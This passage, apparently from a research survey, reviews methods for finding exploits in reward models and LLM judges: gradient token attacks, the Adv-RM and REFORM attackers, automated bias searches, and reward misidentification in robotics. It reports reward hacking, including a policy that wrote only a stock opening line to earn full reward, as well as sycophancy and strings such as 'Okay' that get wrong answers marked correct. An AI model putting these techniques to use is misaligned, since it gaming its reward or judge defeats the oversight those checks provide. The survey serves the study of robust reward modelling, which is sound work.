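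Tiwari and colleagues combined step scores into a total differently for the two model families. Skywork's models estimate the chance of eventual success, so the total was the last step's score. Qwen's model is meant to find the first wrong step, so the total was the lowest step score. Each step's score depends only on the text up to that step, so tokens added at the end can't raise a low score from an earlier step. For Qwen-7B, they therefore inserted the tokens between the question and the solution.

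Even there, the attack lowered the average. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that raising one step's score pushes another below it, and only the lowest counts. This is plausible, but the experiment provides little support for it. Qwen's model differs from Skywork's in its training, its scoring rule and the position of the added tokens, and any of these could matter. Skywork-7B also resisted the attack, although it doesn't use a minimum. A better test would attack the same model with the minimum replaced by an average.

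Eight solutions are too few to interpret the smaller changes. If one held-out solution's score dropped by 0.34 and the other seven did not change, the average would fall by the observed 0.042. Before the attack, the two sets of flawed solutions already differed by 0.371 on the Qwen model, almost nine times as much. The larger fall on the training problems, from 0.658 to 0.437, is also strange because the method is meant to raise the score. Some harmless 100-token introduction would presumably have left the score roughly unchanged, so the optimiser probably missed much better strings.

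The minimum doesn't make the Qwen model safe to train against. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy on its scores, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Unlike the token attack, which had to keep the wrong steps of an existing solution, the policy could avoid a low minimum by leaving such steps out.

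### Why swapping synonyms rarely works

Older attacks on text classifiers make small edits to an existing text. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and StyleAdv rewrites the text in another style. This strategy is sensible for a classifier. If a film review is still obviously positive after three words are replaced with synonyms, but the classifier now labels it negative, the classifier is clearly wrong.

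To succeed against a reward model, an attack must produce an edited response that is worse than the original but scores higher. Swapping in a synonym rarely makes a response worse. A larger edit can make it clearly worse, but the reward model then usually gives it a lower score.

Bukharin and colleagues tried both StyleAdv and TextFooler. For StyleAdv, they had a language model rewrite responses in five styles, including Shakespearean English and biblical prose. It never succeeded when judged by their gold model, even under the looser pair definition. TextFooler, the synonym attack, had some successes, but none under their stricter criterion. They add that both attacks date from a time when language models, such as BERT, were weaker.

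TextFooler did better against three large, publicly available reward models, according to human annotators, who judged it successful on 13 to 20 percent of about 50 pairs per model. But the success rate depended heavily on the judge. For one reward model, it was 56 percent with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and 2 percent with Llama 405B. When judges differ this much, the two responses in a pair are probably about equally good.

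Small edits are more useful when the two responses differ in quality to begin with. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes an attack that starts with a better and a worse response that the reward model ranks correctly. The attack finds the tokens in each response where the gradient of the score is largest, uses GPT-4o to reword the text at those positions without changing the meaning, and repeats this until the ranking flips. The text stays fluent because a language model writes the edits. If the better response is still better after the edits, the reward model's new ranking is wrong.

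That condition is hard to guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, a user describes feeling better when drunk. The better response originally begins by saying that alcohol "is something you use to calm down". After rewording, it opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding". The advice that follows is much the same, but the new opening sounds more approving, so a lower score isn't obviously a mistake.

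### Searching for strings that a policy might write

The strings that gradient methods find are also less useful for predicting what training will produce because their perplexity is so high. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, put it at between a million and 100 million. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, and a value of one million means that each token had, on average, a one-in-a-million probability. If a 100-token string had that perplexity under the reference policy, a policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of about 1,380. Even with β at 0.01, the KL penalty would be almost 14 points, far more than a process reward model with a maximum score of 1 could offset. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to produce gibberish only by scrambling its vocabulary and removing the penalty.

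Li and colleagues search for less surprising strings without using gradients. They target LLM judges that compare a response with a reference answer and output yes or no. They give the judge the question and a cue for the final step of a solution, then collect the continuations to which the judge assigns the highest probability. The search begins with 300 single tokens and narrows to five strings by the time they are seven tokens long. They then submit each string as a complete response and keep the ones that change the verdict from no to yes. These strings have perplexities between 1 and 100.

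In 22 of the 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four test sets, more than 90 percent of questions had at least one string that fooled the judge. The ten strings that Zhao and colleagues had chosen by hand did worse in most cases, but the comparison is uneven because the new pools were much larger. One gave the attacker 936 strings to try on each question. The median success rate for a single string was 30.3 percent.

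The attack works best when the string is the entire response. When Li and colleagues instead added the strings to the end of an incorrect solution, the average success rate was 58.1 percent on Omni-Judge, the most vulnerable judge, and no more than 23 percent on the Qwen and Gemma judges.

Many of the strings that fooled Omni-Judge contained oddities such as special symbols or markers for the speaker's role. After Li and colleagues removed these, along with strings that mentioned a verdict or pointed to the answer, the success rate on Omni-Judge fell from 30.4 to 1.4 percent. On Qwen3-30B, the same filter lowered it only from 98.3 to 94.5 percent. Ordinary words also work on Qwen3-30B. "Okay" alone got between 50 and 87 percent of wrong answers marked correct, depending on the test set.

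## How can a language model be made to write overrated responses?

To get text that is both readable and bad, researchers use a language model as the attacker and give it a goal that good responses don't meet. Training a policy against a reward model also produces readable text, but much of it is good, while token-level search produces clearly bad text that an ordinary policy would rarely write. Bukharin and colleagues train the attacker with reinforcement learning, in a method they call Adv-RM. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, introduce REFORM, which instead steers a deliberately bad model one token at a time. Both methods need only the target reward model's scores, not its gradients.

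### Rewarding the attacker for disagreement

Adv-RM uses two reward models, the target (score r₁) and a second model (score r₂). Bukharin and colleagues rescale both sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two networks usually extrapolate differently beyond their training data, so a large disagreement is a sign of unfamiliar text, and the researchers expect such text to be worse than ordinary answers.

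Maximising disagreement alone could lead the attacker to excellent responses, because two models can both score a response highly and differ only over how highly. So the attacker gets a reward with two cases:

if r₁(x, y) > T(x): reward = r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y)

otherwise: reward = r₁(x, y) − C

The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. An exploit therefore only has to score higher than an ordinary answer. The weight λ makes a low score from the second model count for much more than a high score from the target. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12.

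The constant C makes responses below the threshold earn less than those above it. With C = 25 and λ = 10, this is guaranteed as long as the second model's score stays below 2.5. (The paper gives C as −25, but subtracting a negative number would reward failure, so the minus sign is presumably an error.) The second case also includes the target's score, so an attacker still below the threshold earns more as it gets closer.

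The table applies this reward to three invented responses, with a threshold of 0. The last two columns show what happens without the threshold and with λ = 1.

| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Adv-RM reward | No threshold | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, but the target is too generous | 4.0 | 1.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 | 3.0 |
| Exploit | 0.5 | −2.0 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 2.5 |
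| Bad, and both models score it low | −1.0 | −3.0 | −26.0 | 29.0 | −26.0 |

The exploit gets the highest reward only under the full reward formula. Without the threshold, the attacker gets the highest reward by writing a response that both models score very low, which neither model overrates. With equal weights, the good response gets the highest reward.

The attacker starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each step it writes four responses to a prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the average of the other three. In the synthetic experiment described below, the score the target gave the attacker's responses rose during training, while the second model's score fell.

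Bukharin and colleagues collect responses throughout the run and keep only those that pass two tests. A response must score above the threshold on the target, and its disagreement, r₁ − λ · r₂, must have a z-score above 1.96. The z-score is how many standard deviations the disagreement is above the average for the reference policy's responses. If the disagreement on those responses were normally distributed, 2.5 percent of them would pass the second test.

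Because λ is so large, the filter mostly tests whether the second model's score is low. If λ is 10 and the two models' scores on ordinary responses have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the disagreement is about 9.2, so a response needs a disagreement of about 18 to pass. If the target scores it 0.5, the second model must score it below about −1.8.

### A test with a known standard

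To measure success cheaply, Bukharin and colleagues first used the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as a gold model. They relabeled a public set of comparisons with it and trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels, one as the target and the other as the second model. The two differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data.

For each of 128 prompts, the attacker wrote four responses, and the researchers kept the one whose scores differed most between the reward models. That response met their strict criterion for success if it scored above average on the target model and far below average on the gold model. The attacker never saw the gold model's scores.

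Adv-RM succeeded on 92.9 percent of training prompts and on every test prompt. The baseline, an over-optimised policy, succeeded on 2.9 and 1.3 percent respectively. Its training ran for 150 steps, although its quality peaked at 50. A second baseline reused answers to other prompts unchanged. None of these succeeded, so the target reward model at least did not overrate irrelevant answers.

Bukharin and colleagues also removed parts of the method and measured success on the training prompts again.

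| Version of the attack | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.9 |
| Filtering removed | 73.3 |
| Equal weights for the two reward models | 16.4 |
| Threshold removed | 0.0 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether the parts were removed one at a time or cumulatively. Either way, the results match the invented example. A success requires an above-average score from the target, and without the threshold the attacker has little incentive to keep that score high. The filter matters less, since even without it the attack did about 25 times as well as the over-optimised policy. Most of the advantage therefore comes from changing the attacker's reward rather than from picking the best attempts.

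The attack works surprisingly well even when the two reward models started from the same network and learned from the same comparisons. For almost any prompt, the attacker could find a response that one model scored above average and the other scored very low. Some exploits must therefore be accidents of a single training run. Retraining the target with its data in a different order might remove them, though it would probably introduce others.

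### Three reward models, three weaknesses

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The table lists the weakness each attack found and the second model it used.

| Target | Second reward model | Responses that the target overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | The prompt repeated back, with no answer |
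| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | An in-house model | Long text with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Text without punctuation |

Human annotators judged 79 to 100 percent of the attacks successful, depending on the target. The attacker always had 8 billion parameters, and it could find flaws in a reward model more than 40 times its size.

The three weaknesses are not equally serious. A repeated prompt is useless to the person who asked, and gibberish spoils the text around it. Missing punctuation is the least clear-cut weakness, because the answer may still contain the right information.

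The table shows that each model has some weakness of its own, but it can't show that the models have none in common. The attacker earns a high reward only for responses that the second model scores low. When the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model was the second model, the attacker had to avoid anything that this model also overrated, so the attacks on Skywork and on the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model could not have revealed a weakness that either target shared with that model.

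### Steering a bad policy towards high scores

Pathmanathan and Huang get bad responses from a policy trained to write them, instead of using a second reward model to check that a response is bad. Their data come from two public sets of comparisons, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless and PKU BeaverTails, in which many prompts ask for help with something harmful. They swap the labels in each comparison, so the rejected response becomes the preferred one. A policy trained on the swapped data learns to write responses like the ones people rejected.

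This bad policy proposes each next token, and the reward model's score helps to choose among the proposals:

choose the token v that maximises r(x, y + v) + α · log p(v | x, y)

Here y is the response so far, y + v is the response with token v added, and p is the bad policy's probability for v. The search considers only the bad policy's five most probable tokens. The first term favours tokens that raise the score, the second favours tokens that fit the text, and α sets the balance between them.

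Suppose one token has a probability of 0.6 and would bring the score to 2.0, while another has a probability of 0.05 and would bring it to 4.0. With α = 1, the totals are about 1.5 and 1.0, so the rule picks the likely token. With α = 0.5, they are about 1.7 and 2.5, so it picks the higher-scoring one. Pathmanathan and Huang's code follows this rule a little less strictly, converting the scores and probabilities to a common scale, adding them, and sampling the next token from the result.

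The rule scores unfinished responses with a reward model trained to score complete ones, so each score is only a rough guide to how the finished response will score. Completing the response many times for every candidate token would be more accurate but far too slow. Pathmanathan and Huang use the rough scores because earlier work on generating text with a reward model's guidance found that they worked in practice.

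In this search, a bad response counts as overrated if it scores higher than the preferred response to the same prompt. In one example, a user asks how to obtain and share someone's personal data illegally. The search produced a helpful but badly misspelt answer that scored 6.03, while the preferred response scored 3.38. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that a person would choose the misspelt answer 93 percent of the time. The preferred response also helps with the crime, so the misspelt answer is worse mainly because it is garbled.

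The same method can find good responses that score too low. A policy trained on the original labels proposes the tokens, and the search favours those that lower the score. When a user asked how to launch a cyberattack on a bank, the search produced a refusal with misspellings and capital letters scattered through the words. The refusal scored −1.21, while the rejected response, which explained how to carry out the attack, scored 2.08. This is a clearer error, because a reward model meant to discourage harm should score even a clumsy refusal above instructions for a crime.

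Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with two simpler methods that rewrite existing responses without using the target during the search. The first uses a large language model to make a random change to the text. The second uses one to change a named quality that might affect the score. Pathmanathan and Huang made one attempt per example on 512 test examples from each dataset, and used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that the new responses were still as harmful or harmless as intended.

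The simpler methods found overrated versions of bad responses about as often as REFORM did. REFORM was better at finding underrated good responses, which the simpler methods mostly failed to find. Pathmanathan and Huang's explanation is that rewriting depends on guesses about what affects the score, and the right guesses differ between reward models. This reasonably explains the failures on good responses, but not why the same guesses worked on bad ones.

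This makes REFORM less useful for finding exploits than its overall results suggest. Training pushes policies towards overrated responses, and the search was not clearly better at finding those than asking a language model for a rewrite. Pathmanathan and Huang could have found more overrated responses by letting the bad policy propose ten or more tokens at each step, but they stayed with five because the text became harder to read.

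### Cost, readability and variety

Most of the compute Adv-RM uses goes into training the attacker. This takes about 12 hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, or 192 processor-hours, which is as much as Bukharin and colleagues use to train an ordinary policy. The trained attacker can then write exploits, even for new prompts, with no more compute than any model of its size needs to write text, but each new target reward model requires training a new attacker.

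REFORM needs no reinforcement learning, and the bad policy can be reused on any reward model meant to capture the same preferences. However, each response requires its own search, which scores five candidates per token. A response of 512 tokens, the maximum length in the code, therefore takes 2,560 calls to the reward model. This is practical for a few thousand responses, but millions would require a lot of computation.

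REFORM also has more control over readability. The list of five tokens and the probability term both keep the text close to what the bad policy would write, although the examples still contain many misspellings. Adv-RM's reward has no term for readability, so the attacker starts out writing fluently but can drift into gibberish, as it did against the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Zhang and colleagues did not require readable text, so they did not need a second reward model.

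In mathematics, a program can replace the second reward model. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train an attacker to corrupt correct steps in a solution. The attacker gets a reward of +1 for a wrong step that the process reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it rejects, and −1 if the step is still correct. The program checks whether a step is correct by comparing it with a reference solution for similarity, matching nouns and numbers, and the order of operations.

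This reward has the same purpose as Adv-RM's, but its check doesn't depend on another reward model that could share the target's errors. The check might still mark a valid step as wrong because it takes a different route from the reference solution. It also can't be used for most chatbot prompts, which have no reference solution.

Bukharin and colleagues say that the responses Adv-RM finds are "not very diverse", and suspect that this is why adding too many of them to a reward model's training data does harm. Adv-RM trains its attacker with reinforcement learning, which tends to settle on the first exploit that earns a high reward. REFORM builds each response separately, so an exploit that works on one prompt doesn't become more likely on the next. This should produce more variety, but Pathmanathan and Huang didn't measure it, and their examples mostly contain misspellings, stray capitals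 and rambling sentences.

### What these searches miss

Adv-RM trains the attacker to avoid any response that both reward models overrate. If the target scores a response 2 and the second model scores it 1, the attacker's reward with λ = 10 is −8. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons will share any bias they learned from those comparisons, such as a preference for long answers.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, argue that this leaves out exploits that look like normal answers, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Instead of a second reward model, they use a classifier meant to detect exploits from the target's internal activations. The attacker's reward is the target's score plus a bonus for getting past the classifier, and a KL penalty keeps the text fluent. The classifier has the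 opposite role from the second reward model in Adv-RM, because this attacker gets a higher reward when its responses look genuine. That should lead to subtler exploits, but the reward doesn't require the responses to be bad, so the researchers have to separate the exploits from the good answers afterwards.

They retrained reward models on the outputs found by this attacker and on those found by Adv-RM, and then trained policies against each reward model. They tested sycophancy by having users dispute correct answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the policy's sycophancy rate was 43.1 percent when the reward model was retrained on this attacker's outputs and 47.6 percent when it was retrained on Adv-RM's. This attacker's outputs also led to better results in the other eight combinations of model and problem, which included overlong answers and cheating on programming tests. These results support the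 argument only indirectly, because the experiment measured the policies after retraining, not which exploits each attacker had found. The attackers also differed in more than the use of a second reward model.

REFORM is limited to responses that its bad policy might write. Each token has to be among that policy's five most probable, so the search can't produce the strings of programming terms that Zhang and colleagues found. Their gibberish would also be hard to find by following the scores of unfinished responses, because its score jumped only near the end. The policy has learned to give harmful answers, so it is also unlikely to write a fluent but empty response that just repeats the prompt.

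Adv-RM and REFORM are also likely to miss the same exploits when the labels are wrong. Suppose labellers often preferred a persuasive but false answer to a dull but correct one. Two reward models trained on those labels would both score persuasive false answers highly, so Adv-RM's attacker would avoid such answers. A policy trained on the swapped labels would learn to write dull, correct answers, so REFORM would rarely generate the false ones.

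## Can a search describe a reward model's weaknesses in words?

A search that finds an exploit returns a piece of text, and someone still has to work out which feature of the text raised the score. Some newer searches look for the feature itself and describe it in a sentence, such as "responses with redundant spacing score higher". A developer can check a rule like this on new prompts or write training examples to correct the weakness. Anyone with the reward model can reproduce the score of a single exploit, but a rule is harder to establish because it covers many responses that nobody has scored.

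### Changing one attribute at a time

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* why it is misleading to test a rule by comparing the average scores of responses with and without the attribute. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, the comparison mixes the effects of sentiment and typos, so a reward model that ignores sentiment can seem to penalise negative reviews. On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave a much larger effect of length than their own method did. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

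A counterfactual test compares two versions of the same response. A language model rewrites the response to add the attribute and leave everything else alone, and the reward model scores both versions:

score change = average of r(x, rewritten y) − r(x, y)

The score may rise because the attribute makes responses better, so showing a weakness requires a second measurement, usually from an LLM judge that compares the same two versions. If the score rises but the judge mostly chooses the original, the reward model probably overrates the attribute.

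### Proposing, testing and refining rules

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the whole process. They wrote descriptions of 20 topics, from Python debugging to conspiracy theories, generated user prompts for each, and sampled responses from six language models, most of them small. The search then runs separately for each topic:

1. A language model reads several responses to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that could explain the order. The scores it sees are reversed, so the reward model's favourites look like the worst responses, which encourages the language model to look for faults in them. This step produces 64 candidate attributes.
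2. A rewriter adds each attribute to responses from a small batch of prompts. The search measures the score changes and drops the weakest candidates.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the remaining pairs, and the search drops the attributes it likes most.
4. The search keeps 16 attributes that best combine a large rise in score with a low opinion from the judge. It starts with those that no other attribute beats on both measures.
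5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the search returns to step 2. After five rounds, ten attributes remain.

This evolutionary search tests 320 attributes over five rounds. To see whether the refinement helps, Wang and colleagues compared it with a flat best-of-N search, which tests 320 attributes in one round and keeps the best ten, and with an intermediate version that uses three rounds and eight variations per survivor. The five-round search looked best and the flat search worst, but they ran each version only once, and only six of the 20 topics produced any attributes that passed the final checks. They say a firm conclusion would need more runs.

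### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

The target, Skywork-V2-8B, is from the same series as the reward models that Zhang and colleagues attacked with gibberish. The main search produced 17 candidate biases across seven topics. Wang and colleagues then tested each candidate on separate data with three rewriters. The table shows seven of the candidate biases, with one figure per rewriter.

| Added attribute | Topic | Change in score | Judge chooses the rewritten version (%) |
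|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2, 2, 2 |
| A quotation from a named official, without a citation | Made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 18, 14, 8 |
| Short clarifications in brackets | The model's consciousness | +2.16, +1.47, +1.54 | 36, 39, 26 |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 21, 26, 17 |
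| Common mistakes that lead to getting caught | Unethical behaviour | +1.87, +1.57, +0.12 | 23, 57, 21 |
| The closing words "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Long bullet points instead of short ones | Ideas for TikTok | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 33, 18, 27 |

Wang and colleagues required at least two of the three rewriters to agree, and corrected for testing 17 attributes. By that standard, ten of the 17, including the first five in the table, both raised the score and lowered the judge's opinion.

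The triple spaces are the clearest error. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward increase of 1.2 means the reward model predicts that 77 percent of people would choose the version with extra spaces, but the judge chose it 2 percent of the time. The invented quotations are more worrying. In one case, a response that said it couldn't verify a claim about a video game gained a made-up statement from the game's developer.

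"Hope this helps!" fails the judge's half of the test because the judge shows no preference either way. It still reveals a milder error, since the phrase adds nothing to an answer but raises the score by about 0.9. A policy could therefore gain reward by ending every answer with it.

The rule that responses with redundant spacing score higher also does not hold for every topic. Wang and colleagues tested it on all 20 topics, and triple spaces raised the average score on 13 and lowered it on seven. The change ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for drafting workplace emails. A correct rule therefore has to specify where it applies, and a search that had tested only emails would have rejected redundant spacing as an attribute that raises scores.

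### Recovering planted biases

Wang and colleagues also planted biases to test whether the search would find them. They chose three attributes that a simple program can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headers, and using bulleted or numbered lists. The same reward model served as both the target and the judge. Whenever a response had the attribute, they added a fixed amount to the target's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's. They then added random noise to both scores to imitate the effect of everything else in a response.

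The experiment covers only the first step, in which a language model proposes attributes, so it doesn't show how many planted biases the full search would recover. Wang and colleagues report success rates under different conditions instead of a single total. The language model could propose the affirmative opening even when the noise was much larger than the planted bias. Success depended more on how common the attribute was than on the noise, and was highest when the responses included many with the attribute and many without it. Each rate comes from only ten attempts, so even ten successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 72 percent.

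The first step can't find an attribute that never appears in the samples, so an empty result is weak evidence against rare biases. Later rounds can partly make up for this. The search by Wang and colleagues reached triple spaces even though none of the sampled responses they checked had them, which suggests that it got there by varying another attribute.

### Biases that researchers chose in advance

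The alternative is to decide which biases to look for and design a test for each. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) does this for five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one is from the Allen Institute for AI, and one is an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model.

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias with school arithmetic problems, where an answer can be longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171) and a verbose correct answer (477). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. All five models failed this test. The DeBERTa model favoured verbose answers, while several newer models penalised them and sometimes scored a wrong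 answer above a correct but wordy one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this can create the opposite bias.

To test uncertainty, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. When the answer is wrong, a good reward model should score the hedged version higher, since it is less misleading. All five models scored the unhedged version significantly higher. Hedging the correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy at choosing it over wrong ones by an average of 22.6 percent.

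Fein and colleagues also found that the models still reward sycophancy. They report two biases they describe as new: scores depend on the order in which answers appear and on how closely a response resembles the style of particular language models.

A named bias can be easier to repair than a collection of exploits. Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's internal activations for hedged answers and for direct answers, subtracted one average from the other, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This method needs little labelled data and no retraining. It reduced the biases related to length, uncertainty and answer order, but worked less well on sycophancy and model style, presumably because no single direction captures them.

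Tests like these can be precise, but they only cover biases that someone thought of. Probably no one would have designed a test for triple spaces in answers about politics.

### Explaining one comparison at a time

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's individual scoring decisions. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses, and describes behaviours that may have given one response the higher score. The paper checks each explanation in both directions. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score.

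He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then wrote several explanations for each pair, and they trained it to favour those that passed both checks. They tested it on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. The table gives the percentage of a 4-billion-parameter explainer's explanations that passed both checks.

| Target reward model | Attributes from a fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer, imitation only | Explainer, full training |
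|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 42.9 |

Feedback from the reward model helps, since a small explainer ends up ahead of the much larger model it learned from. But more than half of the small model's explanations still fail. GPT-4o's low success rates also show how often a plausible explanation of a score is wrong. Some explanations may have failed because the rewriter didn't make the change properly.

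He and colleagues then used the explainer to look for biases in RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 pairs of responses, they identified six suspicious behaviours: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, mentioning related topics nobody asked about, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. For example, the polished version of "You can expect around 70% accuracy" is "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%." They used GPT-5.5 to help decide which behaviours were unrelated to quality, so the list partly reflects another model's judgement.

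The last behaviour seems to contradict Fein and colleagues, who found that expressing uncertainty lowers scores. The two studies used different reward models, but they also tested different ways of expressing uncertainty. "I'm not entirely sure" sounds like ignorance, whereas "roughly 80–90% confidence" sounds like expertise. A rule about "uncertainty" would be too vague to predict either result.

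To test whether the rules were useful, He and colleagues rewrote rejected responses to include the suspicious behaviours and retrained each reward model to keep scoring them below the preferred ones. They compared this with retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2 to 78.7 percent with the targeted examples and to 76.2 percent with ordinary data. The difference was larger on JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 69.0 to 74.5 percent with the targeted examples and to 70.1 percent with ordinary data. The Skywork model improved by only about one point on each test.

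### When a rewrite changes something else

All these rules depend on rewrites that change only the named attribute, and language models often change more than that. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change nothing else. To demonstrate the problem, they added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, an attribute that shouldn't matter. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

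Their solution is to rewrite the response a second time, back to its original attribute, and compare the two rewrites:

effect = r(x, y rewritten twice) − r(x, y rewritten once)

The second rewrite started with a vowel again but had no typos, and it also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. Across the dataset, the estimate from single rewrites became less accurate as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

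Double rewriting also has limits. The unwanted changes cancel out if the rewriter makes them equally when adding and removing the attribute, and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. Fixing typos probably meets both conditions. Changes in length often don't, because adding a quotation makes the response longer and removing one makes it shorter.

Wang and colleagues compared single rewrites with the originals, so their results could have this problem. They told the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone, and they used three rewriters so that the results wouldn't depend on the habits of one, though this doesn't help with habits that all three share. GPT-5 mini graded how well each rewrite kept everything else the same, and it gave at least 95 percent of each rewriter's pairs a 9 or 10 out of 10.

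The problem remained for long bullet points. Given the same instruction, one rewriter's versions raised the score by 6.37 and another's by only 0.27, so much of the larger rise probably came from something other than the named attribute. The requirement that two rewriters agree worked here, because this candidate failed it.

The judge also provides some protection. If a rewriter improves a response in other ways while adding an attribute, the judge should tend to choose the new version, which makes the attribute less likely to count as a bias. A more likely mistake is giving a real weakness the wrong name. When the score rises and the response gets worse, the pair is an exploit whatever caused the rise, but training examples based on the wrong name may not fix the cause. The cause would be easy to check for triple spaces, because a one-line program can add them without changing any words.

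## How are learned rewards probed in control tasks and robotics?

In control tasks and robotics, a reward model scores a trajectory, which is a sequence of states (such as joint positions or camera images) and the actions taken between them. States and actions are usually continuous, so an attacker can change them by small amounts, which is impossible with tokens. If a neural network predicts how each action changes the state, the attacker can pass gradients through that network to calculate how a small change to the first action would affect the reward 50 steps later.

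True quality is also often easier to measure. Many experiments run in a simulator or video game that calculates the true reward, and the researchers hide it from the policy. But physics limits which trajectories a policy can produce, so a search that ignores those limits can find high-scoring trajectories that could never happen.

### Frozen rewards in games

The earliest probes were training runs against a frozen reward model. The method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* normally collects comparisons throughout training, but in one variation the researchers collected them all at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The early comparisons covered only the states an untrained policy visits, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

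Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested learned reward models on nine games. In most runs, a program that could read the game score answered the comparisons, up to 6,800 per run. They froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than when the reward model was still learning, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, with game scores collapsing as predicted reward rose dramatically.

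One cause was timing, because the reward models generally matched the game score well over 1,000 steps but less precisely over 25. In some games, an agent could exploit this. For example, if a reward model gives credit just before a point is scored, an agent might repeat the lead-up without ever scoring. During normal training, new comparisons corrected such behaviour once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models, although scores also dropped temporarily in normal training, especially when the labels were noisy.

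### High test accuracy and failed policies

These reward models could have failed because they had too little data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tried to rule that out by training each reward model on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of trajectories. In their three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They generated the trajectories by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy, and labelled each pair using the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

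| Task | Reward model's test accuracy (%) | Success with learned reward (%) | Success with true reward (%) | Learned reward's score for the first policy | Learned reward's score for the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the learned reward was higher for the worse policy in every task. Reinforcement learning had therefore worked as intended, and the fault was in the reward model.

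In the feeding task, almost every training trajectory approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a smaller distance. Suppose the reward is minus the signed difference in centimetres. A spoon 5 cm in front of the mouth scores −5 and a spoon at the mouth scores 0, which is the right order, but a spoon 5 cm past the mouth scores +5. Because the learned reward kept increasing past the mouth, the policy learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

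In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds, which happened to correlate with success in the training data. Removing these irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy but raised test accuracy only slightly. In some of the other experiments, higher validation accuracy came with a worse policy. A test set drawn from the same trajectories as the training data has the same gaps, so it can't reveal exploits that fall in those gaps.

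### Searching before deployment

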